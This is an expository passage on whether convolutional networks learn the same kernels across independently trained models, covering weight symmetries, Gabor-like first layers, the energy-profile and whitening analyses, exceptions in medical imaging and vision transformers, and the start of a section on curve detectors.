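# Which Layers of Convolutional Networks Learn the Same Kernels Across Models

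## What a kernel computes, and what it means for two networks to share one

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called kernels or filters, across the output of the layer below and records how strongly each place matches. These numbers, the network's weights, start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two networks that start from different random numbers finish with different weights, and how much their kernels have in common has to be measured.

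Convolutional networks are usually thought to share many kernels in the first layer and progressively fewer in later layers. Networks trained on natural images nearly all develop first-layer kernels that look like Gabor filters (striped edge detectors) or blobs of colour, so regularly that practitioners who see anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. The last layer has to be specific to the training task, because each of its output units stands for one class. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues reasoned that there must be a transition from general to specific somewhere in between, and they measured it by moving trained layers from one network into another. The field concluded from their results that deeper kernels are progressively more specialised. In 2025, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues disputed this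 in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, arguing that the spatial kernels in one family of networks stay general at every depth.

Whether networks learn the same kernels matters to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) speculated that analogous features (properties of the image that units respond to) and analogous circuits (features plus the weights between them) form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. If it holds in the strongest sense, a researcher who has worked out how one curve detector operates has explained it for every network that contains one, and the field could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah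 and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal, and thought that the study of circuits would survive even if the claim failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes strong universality from an intermediate case, weak universality, in which even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to the next.

### From a patch of pixels to an array of weights

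Take this 3×3 kernel:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Convolution lays a kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. Suppose a 3×3 kernel has weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row, and a greyscale patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, with pixel values 10, 10 and 90 in each row. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, so the total is 240. An evenly grey patch gives 0, and the mirror image of the first patch gives −240. The layer then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a bias of zero, this kernel outputs 240 for the dark-to-bright vertical edge and 0 for the other two patches.

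The kernel then moves one pixel along and repeats the sum with the same nine weights. On a 5×5 image it fits in nine positions, so the output is a 3×3 map. In general, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, set out, an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, a border of $p$ zeros on each side and a step of $s$ pixels give an output of width $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s\rfloor+1$. (Strictly speaking the operation is cross-correlation, because convolution in signal processing flips the kernel first. For learned kernels the difference is immaterial: training can just as well arrive at the flipped version.)

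A colour image consists of three grids, or channels: red, green and blue. A kernel then needs a separate $k \times k$ grid of weights for each channel, and the layer adds the results together. Each kernel produces one output channel. A layer with $C_{out}$ kernels therefore hands $C_{out}$ maps to the next layer, whose kernels need that many grids each. For output channel $i$, before bias and ReLU,

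$$Y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{C_{in}}K_{i,j}*X_j$$

where $X_j$ is input channel $j$, the star stands for the sliding sum, and $K_{i,j}$ is the grid of weights that links the two channels. All the weights together form an array, the weight tensor, of size $C_{out}\times C_{in}\times k\times k$. Dumoulin and Visin illustrate it with a layer that has two channels in, three out and 3×3 grids. Its array is 3×2×3×3 and holds 54 weights, which make up three kernels and six grids.

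People use "kernel" for three different objects: the full kernel, with all its $C_{in}$ grids; a single grid $K_{i,j}$, also called a spatial slice or spatial kernel; and the unit, meaning the output channel together with its responses to images. The distinction hardly matters in the first layer, but it matters a lot in later ones. In a layer with 512 input channels and 3×3 grids, a slice has 9 weights and a full kernel has 4,608. Nine weights can form only a limited number of distinct shapes, so two networks could easily share all their slice patterns without having one full kernel in common.

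Depth also changes what a weight refers to. A 3×3 kernel in the first layer covers 3×3 pixels. A 3×3 kernel in the second layer covers nine neighbouring positions of the first layer's output, which together cover 5×5 pixels of the image, and a third such layer covers 7×7. This region is the unit's receptive field. One can print a first-layer kernel as a small colour picture because its channels are colours. The weights of a deeper kernel apply to the outputs of other units, so a slice is hard to relate to the image until one knows what unit $j$ responds to. Olah and colleagues interpreted a 5×5 slice between an early curve detector and a later one in this way. Its positive weights lie along an arc, which makes sense if the later unit detects a short tangent piece at each point of a longer curve.

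### Four architectures and two kinds of convolution

Much of the evidence comes from four network designs. AlexNet is the eight-layer network that Krizhevsky and colleagues used to win the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG, from 2014, has 16 or 19 layers and uses 3×3 kernels in its convolutional layers. ResNet, from 2015, has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which made networks of 50 to 152 layers practical to train. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a modernised ResNet whose 7×7 spatial kernels each act on a single channel.

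That last property separates it from the others. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet use standard convolution, as in the formula above, where every pair of input and output channels has its own grid. (The original AlexNet split some of its layers into two halves, but the principle is the same.) ConvNeXt uses depthwise convolution followed by a 1×1, or pointwise, convolution. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, write the combination as

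$$Y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{C_{in}}W_{i,j}\,(K_j*X_j)$$

Here input channel $j$ has only one spatial kernel, $K_j$, and $W_{i,j}$ is a single number. This is a standard convolutional layer with the restriction $K_{i,j}=W_{i,j}K_j$, so for a given input channel, all output channels must use scaled copies of one pattern. In ConvNeXt the equivalence is only approximate, because there is a normalisation step between the two operations. With 96 channels in and out and 7×7 kernels, the restriction reduces the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920.

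More importantly, the restriction separates detecting spatial patterns from mixing channels, which standard convolution does with the same weights. In a depthwise network, we can therefore study the spatial kernels alone, at any depth. In the example just given, however, they account for only 4,704 of the 13,920 weights, about a third, and we can't infer anything about the mixing weights from a finding about the spatial kernels.

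### Why raw weights do not line up

Two networks that learned the same thing could still have weights that look nothing alike. Let $H$ be the horizontal counterpart of $V$, with rows of −1s, 0s and 1s from top to bottom. Network A has $V$ as channel 1 and $H$ as channel 2, and a unit in its next layer weights their outputs by 2 and −3. Where $V$ outputs 240 and $H$ outputs 60, the unit computes 2×240 − 3×60 = 300. Network B is identical except that it stores $H$ first, so its next-layer weights are −3 and 2. Its unit computes −3×60 + 2×240 = 300, and the two networks agree on every image.

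A naive number-by-number comparison makes networks A and B look unrelated or even opposed. Channel 1 of A is $V$ and channel 1 of B is $H$, and the correlation between those two grids is exactly zero. In the next layer, the comparison is between (2, −3) and (−3, 2), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92.

The channels of any hidden layer can be reordered in any way without changing the network's output, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about $10^{35160}$ orderings for the 16-layer VGG and $10^{55109}$ for the 50-layer ResNet, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Which ordering a training run ends in depends only on the random seed. In ReLU networks, one can also double $V$ and halve the next layer's weight on it (from 2 to 1) without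 changing the output. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that for ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, reordering channels and rescaling them by positive factors are the only sufficiently smooth transformations of the whole weight space that always preserve the function.

Their formula also makes it plain why the first layer is a special case. If $P_l$ is the reordering of layer $l$, then, leaving scale aside, the weights change as

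$$K'_l=P_l\,K_l\,P_{l-1}^{-1},\qquad P_0=I$$

The input channels are red, green and blue in the same order in every network, so $P_0$ is the identity, and one can compare two first layers by matching whole kernels by eye. In the second layer, the slices inside each kernel also follow the arbitrary order of the first layer's units, and one has to undo this shuffle, a step called alignment, before comparing the weights. Alignment assumes that the units in the layer below have counterparts in the other network. If a first-layer unit of A has no counterpart in B, no ordering of the second-layer slices is correct, and the problem gets worse with depth. ResNets are somewhat more constrained, because the shortcut adds a block's input to its output channel by channel, which forces both into the same order. Only the channels inside the block can be reordered independently.

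One way to avoid alignment is to pool all the slices of a layer in each network and compare the two collections, ignoring scale. This works because reordering moves slices without altering them. However, the comparison discards information about which units each slice connects.

### Four senses of "the same kernel"

Two kernels can be the same in that their weights form the same pattern, usually up to scale. First-layer edge kernels recur across networks in this sense. Ainsworth and colleagues note that two first-layer units with equal weights compute the same feature, biases aside. Equal weights guarantee much less in deeper layers, because identical kernels compute different things when the layers below them differ. It also matters whether "pattern" refers to the full kernel or to a slice.

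One can instead ignore the weights, show both networks the same images, and check whether two units respond to the same ones. This measures what the units do in practice, and it works for layers at any depth. Its weakness is that different features often occur together in photographs. Olah and colleagues give the example of detectors for fur texture and dog bodies, which could correlate highly even though the features are importantly different.

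A third possibility is that two groups of units match even though no individual units do. Suppose network C replaces $V$ and $H$ with the diagonal edge detectors $V+H$ and $V-H$. Each has a cosine of only 0.71, in absolute value, with either kernel of A. Yet $V$ is half their sum and $H$ is half their difference, so the two pairs span the same subspace and carry the same information before ReLU. After ReLU this is no longer exact, because the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the next layer of a purely linear network can undo any invertible mixing of hidden units, while nonlinear functions restrict which mixings can be undone. With ReLU, only reordering and rescaling can be.

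Researchers disagree about how much mixing a comparison should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the options in a hierarchy from permutations through rotations to arbitrary linear maps. The more of these transformations a measure ignores, the fewer differences it can detect. For example, if a layer has more units than there are test images, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map treats all full-rank layers as equivalent.

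Finally, kernels can be the same in how useful they are. Yosinski and colleagues define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which a network can use them for task B, and they point out that the result depends on how similar A and B are. People often use "generality" and "universality" interchangeably, but a kernel is universal if it recurs in independently trained networks, whether or not it is useful for other tasks. For example, every network trained on ImageNet might contain a dog-head detector that is of little use for reading house numbers. Successful reuse also doesn't prove that two networks have the same features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used model stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another through a small trained connection. They successfully stitched models from entirely different tasks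 and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers.

Inspecting kernels and comparing weights test whether networks share patterns, matching units tests whether they share responses, comparing whole layers tests whether they share subspaces, and moving layers between networks tests whether what one learned is useful to another. These methods can therefore give different results for the same pair of networks without any of them being wrong. Networks A and C above match poorly unit by unit but perfectly as subspaces. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, likewise notes that how far the representations of neural networks in general appear to converge depends crucially on the chosen metric. The usual claim about kernels combines two senses, since it starts with a pattern that recurs in the first layer and ends with a loss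 of usefulness in the later ones. The spatial slices of deep kernels could recur in every network even if the deep units that mix them respond to quite different things.

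## Edge and colour kernels in the first layer

The simplest way to check whether two networks share first-layer kernels is to print the kernels and look at them. When Krizhevsky and colleagues did this for AlexNet in 2012, most of its 96 kernels, each 11 pixels square, showed parallel light and dark stripes that faded towards the border. Others were smooth blobs of colour. The network was split across two graphics processors, with mostly colourless kernels on one and mostly coloured kernels on the other. This separation appeared in every training run, whatever the starting weights, although which processor had the coloured kernels varied.

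### The Gabor function

Stripes that fade out have a standard formula, the Gabor function. Oxford University Press' *Gabor Patches*, a teaching page on vision, describes the pattern as a sine wave grating seen through a Gaussian window, meaning a window that is clear in the middle and darkens smoothly towards the edge. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the weight at position $(x,y)$, counted in pixels from the centre of the kernel, as

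$$G(x,y)=A\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos(2\pi x'/\lambda-\phi)$$

where $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ is the position measured across the stripes. The exponential is the window and the cosine is the grating. $A$ sets the overall strength and $\sigma$ the width of the window. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, $\theta$ is the direction in which one crosses the stripes, and the phase $\phi$ slides the stripes along underneath the window. Many versions add an aspect ratio, which stretches the window along the stripes. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), for example, uses a ratio of 0.5 and windows that hold two to four oscillations, on the basis of measurements in visual cortex.

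Changing the phase can turn a line detector into an edge detector. With $A=1$, $\sigma=2.2$, $\lambda=5.66$ and $\theta=0$, the kernel has vertical stripes. When $\phi=0$, the seven weights along its middle row are −0.39, −0.40, 0.40, 1, 0.40, −0.40 and −0.39, and it detects a bright vertical line on a dark ground. When $\phi=\pi/2$, the weights are 0.07, −0.53, −0.81, 0, 0.81, 0.53 and −0.07. This kernel is a smoother version of $V$ from the previous section and detects an edge from dark to bright. The first kind of kernel is called even because mirroring leaves it unchanged, and the second is called odd because mirroring flips its signs.

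A colour kernel can have a separate strength $A$ for each of its three channels. Equal strengths produce a black-and-white edge detector, and strengths of opposite sign produce one for edges between two colours. A colour blob has the window but no stripes.

*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first layer of a trained network and found both odd and even kernels at many orientations. However, it analysed only the 48 kernels with the best fit. The first layer also contained plain Gaussian kernels unless the network had a separate filtering stage in front of it, so the statement that first layers learn Gabor filters is shorthand for a mixture of kernel types.

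### The same patterns without labels

Researchers knew these patterns long before AlexNet. In 1996 Olshausen and Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build any patch of a natural photograph. This method, sparse coding, produced localised, oriented stripes. A year later Bell and Sejnowski got edge filters from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for patterns whose strengths vary independently of one another. Neither method uses labels or any task beyond describing the patches efficiently.

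Convolutional networks don't need to be trained for efficiency to learn these kernels either. AlexNet was trained only to name the object in a picture. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the same kernels appear in networks that learn to classify and in unsupervised networks that model the probability of images or learn sparse descriptions. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, add models that predict the next frame of a film or look for properties that change slowly over time. By 2024 Gabor-like first layers counted as common knowledge. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) mentions them in one sentence, as known from a wide range of settings, before turning to deeper layers.

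Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice respond to Gabor-like patterns, which is why vision laboratories use Gabor patches as test images. These patterns are much the same as those that first-layer edge kernels respond to, which suggests that the cause lies in natural images rather than in a detail of how engineers train networks, but the resemblance doesn't identify the cause.

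### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the similarity between first layers numerically instead of comparing pictures of their kernels. Looking at pictures doesn't measure how similar two layers are, and it works badly for networks like VGG, whose 3×3 kernels are too small to show stripes clearly.

Their method starts from the images. One cuts many small patches out of the training images and writes each as a list of pixel values, 27 of them for a 3×3 colour patch. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction $u_1$ in which the patches vary most, the direction $u_2$, perpendicular to the first, in which they vary most after that, and so on. In natural images these directions are close to waves. The leading ones are coarse, such as overall brightness, and the later ones are finer and finer stripes. For a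 layer with $K$ kernels $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the energy profile records how strongly the kernels respond along each direction:

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

Suppose a patch has only two grey pixels, side by side. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so $u_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, their shared brightness, and $u_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the difference between them. Take a layer with the kernels $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first kernel has a product of 0 with $u_1$ and 1.41 with $u_2$, and the second has 0.71 with both. Averaging the squared products gives $e_1^2=(0+0.5)/2=0.25$ and $e_2^2=(2+0.5)/2=1.25$, so this layer is more sensitive to differences than to brightness. Chowers and Weiss compare two real layers by computing the correlation coefficient between their profiles.

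They trained an 11-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. They varied the random seed and the number of first-layer kernels, and also trained an 18-layer ResNet. The last row of the table comes from an experiment with random labels, described below.

| Energy profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
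|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG, different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG and ResNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| VGG, true and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The trained profiles are all low for very coarse and very fine patterns and peak at intermediate frequencies. Before training, the profile is roughly flat because random weights favour no frequency. The near-zero correlations in the fourth row are therefore less informative than they look. A correlation coefficient depends only on how the profiles vary around their means, and the variation in a flat profile is noise, so almost any trained profile would have scored about zero. The row confirms little beyond the fact that the agreement between seeds is not left over from the starting weights.

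The bigger limitation is that very different kernels can have the same profile. Chowers and Weiss acknowledge that their measure does not change when the kernels are reordered, all rescaled, or rotated. Rotation here means mixing the kernels with one another, not turning the picture. In the two-pixel example, replacing the kernels with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, gives $(2,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,-1)/\sqrt2$. Neither resembles an old kernel, but the profile is still 0.25 and 1.25. The kernels $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(1.12,\,-1.12)$, which are $u_1$ and $u_2$ rescaled, also have this profile. Similarly, a set of plain waves that run across the whole patch could match the profile of a layer full of Gabor kernels, even though none of the waves is a localised edge detector.

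A correlation of 0.99 between seeds therefore means that two networks distribute their sensitivity over spatial frequencies almost identically, but not that they contain the same edge detectors. The evidence for shared edge detectors is still mostly visual. Chowers and Weiss print kernels from different ImageNet networks that look much alike.

### Random labels and frozen kernels

Chowers and Weiss argue from two experiments that the agreement is not explained by the usefulness of intermediate frequencies for recognising objects. The proposed reasoning is that networks rely on these frequencies because fine detail is often noise and very coarse variation often comes from the lighting.

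One experiment froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above, on CIFAR-10. Random weights have a flat frequency profile, which should reduce accuracy if recognising objects depends on a particular profile. In the deeper networks, freezing the layer made almost no difference to loss or accuracy, in training or on new images. The gap from fully trained networks narrowed with depth, evidently because the later layers learned to compensate.

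In 2014, by contrast, Yosinski and colleagues found that AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell off quickly when even the first one or two layers consisted of frozen random kernels. They cautioned that other layer sizes or starting weights might do much better, and the differences between VGG and AlexNet could matter here. A VGG first layer applies 64 kernels to patches of 27 numbers, so even random kernels preserve everything in the patch before ReLU, and later layers can recombine it. AlexNet applies 96 kernels to patches of 363 numbers and moves four pixels at a time, which leaves later layers less able to make up for poor kernels. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither study varied kernel size with the first layer frozen. Still, the result of Chowers and Weiss should not be generalized to all first layers.

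For the second experiment they assigned every training image a random label. A large network can memorise such labels, but there are no object categories left for its kernels to be good at. The energy profiles nevertheless correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. (Whether deeper layers also survive random labels is a separate matter, which belongs with the comparisons of weights.)

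The random-label result is stronger evidence than the frozen-layer test, which shows that a network can manage without the usual kernels but leaves open that they could still help when present. With random labels, the same frequency profile emerges although knowledge of objects can't have contributed, so Chowers and Weiss rule out that the profile comes from anything specific to recognising objects. The kernels must still be of some help in fitting the data, even when the labels are nonsense, because gradient descent changes weights only in directions that reduce the error.

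### A formula from linear networks

If the task does not determine the profile, the remaining candidates are the images and the training procedure. To see how these could determine it, Chowers and Weiss studied a network simple enough to solve analytically. It has a single convolutional layer, no ReLU, and an output that averages the responses over all positions. Training minimises the squared error between output and label.

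Write $\bar p$ for the average patch of an image, $\bar w$ for the average kernel and $y$ for the label. The output is then proportional to $\bar w\cdot\bar p$. Because only the average kernel matters, every training step moves all the kernels by the same amount:

$$\bar w(t)=\bar w(t-1)-\eta\,\bigl(A\,\bar w(t-1)-b\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the average of $\bar p\,\bar p^{\top}$ over the training images, and $b$ is the average of $y\,\bar p$. Now let $s_i^2$ be the variance of the image patches along direction $u_i$. If different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is the first assumption, $A$ has the same principal directions as the patches, with strengths proportional to $s_i^2$. The equation then splits into a separate one for each direction. Starting from an average kernel of zero, the steps form a geometric series, and after $t$ of them (with constant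 factors absorbed into $\eta$)

$$u_i\cdot\bar w(t)=\frac{1-(1-\eta s_i^2)^t}{s_i^2}\,(u_i\cdot b)$$

The labels enter only through $b$. The second assumption is that they are uncorrelated with each principal component taken singly. With unlimited data $u_i\cdot b$ would then be zero. In a finite training set some accidental correlation always remains, and its typical size is proportional to $s_i$, since directions with more variation produce larger accidents. Putting this in gives

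$$e_i\approx c\,\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta s_i^2)^t\right|}{s_i}$$

plus a remainder that shrinks with the size of the starting weights. The labels have dropped out, and all that is left is the variance of the patches, the learning rate and the number of steps.

This explains the peak at intermediate frequencies. Natural images vary a lot at coarse scales and very little at fine ones. For a coarse component, $s_i$ is large, so the numerator soon reaches 1 and $e_i$ settles at the small value $c/s_i$. For a very fine component, the numerator is still only about $\eta t s_i^2$, so $e_i$ is about $c\eta t s_i$, which is also small. The maximum lies in between and moves towards finer patterns as training continues.

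In the two-pixel example, suppose each pixel has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Then $s_1^2=1.9$ for brightness and $s_2^2=0.1$ for the difference. With $\eta=0.1$ and $c=1$, the profile after one step is 0.14 and 0.03, so the layer responds mainly to brightness. After 100 steps it is 0.73 and 2.0, and with unlimited training it would reach 0.73 and 3.16. In that limit $e_i=c/s_i$, so the strength of the response to actual images, $e_is_i$, is the same for both components. Signal engineers call this whitening, and it removes the correlations between neighbouring positions. Theorists of vision had proposed decades earlier that the first stage of a visual system should do this to avoid transmitting the same information repeatedly. Training the linear network produces whitening without anyone specifying it, and stopping early makes it partial.

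The derivation has three weak points. It assumes that different patches of a photograph are uncorrelated, but Chowers and Weiss measured correlations above 0.5 between colour values ten pixels apart. It also treats $|u_i\cdot b|$ as approaching a fixed multiple of $s_i$ as the data grow, but the mean and spread of $|u_i\cdot b|$ shrink at the same rate, so in any one training set the individual components should still scatter widely around the formula. Finally, all kernels in the linear network receive identical updates, so it ends up with $K$ copies of a single kernel, each added to its own random initial weights, and can't account for a layer that contains edges at a dozen orientations.

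Given all that, the formula fits real networks surprisingly well. Chowers and Weiss fixed the learning rate and chose the number of steps that gave the best match. The formula then correlated at 0.94 with the profiles of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA, and 0.90 on average for five ImageNet models, against about 0.1 for untrained weights. Fitting a parameter always improves the match somewhat, but they also made predictions that could have failed. When they relabelled CIFAR-10 by how much of one principal component each image contained, which breaks the second assumption, the profiles for true and random labels stopped correlating. When they instead amplified one component in all the images, the profile changed as the formula predicted. The partial whitening also appears in ordinary networks. At a distance of ten pixels, trained first layers reduce the correlation from above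 0.5 to about 0.2, while random kernels leave it almost unchanged.

### Why edges rather than waves

However, variances and pairwise correlations can't explain the kernels' shapes. A layer that whitens its input still does so after any orthogonal mixing of its kernels, so localised edges and patch-wide waves would whiten it equally well, and something else must explain why the layer learns edges.

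Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, look for the origin of edge kernels in the statistics that remain after whitening. Independent component analysis (ICA) takes whitened patches and finds the directions along which their values are furthest from a bell curve. Edge detectors fit this criterion because their output is close to zero on most patches and large on a few. When Ricci and colleagues ran ICA on 100,000 ImageNet patches, the filters resembled AlexNet's first layer, whereas the principal components of the same patches were waves spread over the whole patch.

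They also followed three networks through training and measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs, which is zero for a bell curve and large when rare extreme values dominate. It stayed near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levelled off. Rough Gabor kernels appeared in AlexNet during the rise and became sharper afterwards. This fits the whitening result, since pairwise statistics would determine how much of each frequency a layer picks up, and higher-order statistics such as kurtosis would determine the rotation. The timing suggests that the rise in kurtosis and the appearance of the kernels are linked, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

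Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, studied a single ReLU unit that learns to tell signals with long-range correlations from signals with short-range ones. They derived an equation for early training and used it to predict where on the input the unit's weights would concentrate. The prediction was exactly right in 26 of 28 runs. Whether the weights concentrate at all depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. The unit learns a localised bump if the values cluster at two extremes (negative excess kurtosis), but a wave across the entire input if they have heavy tails (positive excess kurtosis).

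Inputs that are far from a bell curve therefore don't always produce localised kernels, and the direction of the departure matters. For one family of inputs, the signal that reaches the unit has infinite kurtosis, yet the unit still learns a sine wave. ICA, however, found localised filters on the kind of heavy-tailed data where the networks had failed to find them. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the kurtosis of a unit's input signal is the wrong quantity for explaining localisation, and Ricci and colleagues tracked much the same quantity. ICA thus predicts what first-layer kernels look like but may not describe how a network learns them. The model of Lufkin and colleagues is also incomplete, because its units show no preference for any orientation, whereas Gabor kernels are both localised and oriented.

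Another approach leaves the statistics of images out entirely. Marchetti and colleagues start from symmetry. Suppose that the input is a signal on a ring of $d$ positions and that the network's output stays the same when the signal shifts around the ring. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must compute the same function. Marchetti and colleagues add the condition that two weight vectors of equal length can compute the same function only if they differ by a phase, that is, by a complex number of absolute value 1. Each shift then merely multiplies the weights by a phase, and the only vectors with this property are waves:

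$$w(g)=u\,e^{-2\pi i m g/d}$$

where $g$ is the position, $m$ is a whole number and $u$ is a constant. Their general theorem covers any finite group of symmetries. For rotations, for example, it gives circular waves, and networks trained to ignore rotation do learn weights that resemble them.

The argument would explain why networks with different data and objectives learn similar features, but it does not adequately explain convolutional kernels. The theorem needs complex-valued weights, and it yields waves that fill the whole input rather than localised ones. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave Gabor filters to future work. The theorem also gives no reason to expect wave-like kernels in a convolutional network that averages over all positions. Apart from border effects, shifting the input leaves such a network's output unchanged whatever its kernels are, which violates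 the phase condition.

Scale-space theory derives ideal filters for a vision system from general principles, and these filters are derivatives of the Gaussian bell curve rather than Gabor functions. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes them as a well-founded choice for the first layer and argues for using them in higher layers as well. The first derivative of a Gaussian is an edge detector and the second is a line detector. On a grid a few pixels wide, both are hard to distinguish from Gabor functions with suitable parameters, so the appearance of the kernels is not enough to determine which theory is right.

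### First layers that look different

If natural images are responsible for the usual kernels, other images might not produce them. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays. A small convolutional network that started from random weights learned no Gabor kernels. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, training on medical images erased some of its Gabor kernels. Its area under the ROC curve on the retina task was almost the same from either starting point (95.7% against 95.8%).

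In the much larger ResNet-50, by contrast, the first-layer kernels barely changed during medical training, so random kernels still looked random at the end and Gabor kernels were still Gabor kernels. If a medical network started from ImageNet weights, the edge detectors in its first layer may therefore not be evidence of what networks learn from medical images. Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour (2020) report an even clearer case in *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*. Their networks, trained to outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, worked well although the kernels still looked random after training.

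These exceptions don't all have the same cause. In the small network of Raghu and colleagues, the kernels changed a good deal during training but became something other than edge and colour kernels, which suggests that the images or the task made the difference. In the ResNet and the three-dimensional networks, the kernels hardly changed, which suggests that the later layers could learn the task without much change in the first. Unusual kernels are therefore a good reason to suspect a bug in a network trained on natural images, but not in one trained on scans.

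The step size also matters. AlexNet's kernels move four pixels at a time, and Yosinski and colleagues mention that Zeiler and Fergus got better results in 2013 with 7×7 kernels and a step of two. In vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, the first layer is a convolution whose step equals its kernel width. This layer, called the patch embedding, cuts the image into squares of, say, 16×16 pixels and applies each kernel once per square. A small edge detector is much less useful there, because it would detect only edges at one particular spot in a square, and the layer would need a separate copy for every other spot.

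The first layers of vision transformers seem less alike across models. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) compared the patch embeddings of DINOv2, which was trained without labels, with those of DeiT III, which was trained to classify. The filters looked qualitatively different, with more high-frequency patterns in DINOv2 and clearer patterns in DeiT III. The paper showed the filters' leading principal components rather than the filters themselves, so the comparison is rough. In convolutional networks, by contrast, the training objective hardly seemed to matter.

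*ResVision* (2026) examined the patch embedding of a model that takes both images and text. The layer's weights have an effective rank of about 242, meaning that they are concentrated in about 242 of 768 directions, but the finest stripes that the pixel grid can represent can still be reconstructed accurately from its output. Fine detail is lost later in the model. Swapping the light and dark stripes of a grating with two cycles per 32 pixels changed the patch embedding's output by 1.42, but changed the model's final visual output by only 0.07.

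## Finding the same detector by hand in several networks

Printing the kernels doesn't help much past the first layer. To check whether two networks share a deeper detector, researchers work out what a unit in one network responds to, then look for a unit in the other that responds to the same thing. Most of this work started from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 2014 network in which most layers apply kernels of several sizes side by side.

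### How to tell what a unit responds to

The quickest way to guess what a unit detects is to run the network on its training images and collect those that activate the unit most. If they all contain curves, the unit may be a curve detector. But many of the images that most strongly activate unit 379 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b (3b:379 for short) show clocks, and one can't tell from these alone whether the unit detects curves or clocks. The images that activate a unit moderately may also look different from the top ones, so careful researchers sample images across the whole range of activations.

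Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise $x$, computes how the unit's activation $a(x)$ depends on each pixel, and repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever emerges from the noise is there because it increased the activation, so Olah and colleagues regard the method as evidence of a causal link, which photographs alone can't provide. One can also optimise several images together and reward them for differing from each other, which should expose a second, unrelated preference if the unit has one. However, the method finds what drives a unit hardest, and that may not be what usually activates it.

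Tuning curves come from neuroscience. The researcher draws simple artificial images that vary in one property, such as orientation, and plots the unit's activation against that property. This gives a numerical measure of the unit's response, but only for the properties the researcher thought to vary.

The remaining method is to read the unit's incoming weights, which show how the network computes the response. Those weights connect the unit to units in the layer below, so the layers have to be read from the bottom up.

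### The curve detector, from stimulus to weights

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used these methods on a family of ten units in mixed3b. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with the reward for variety.

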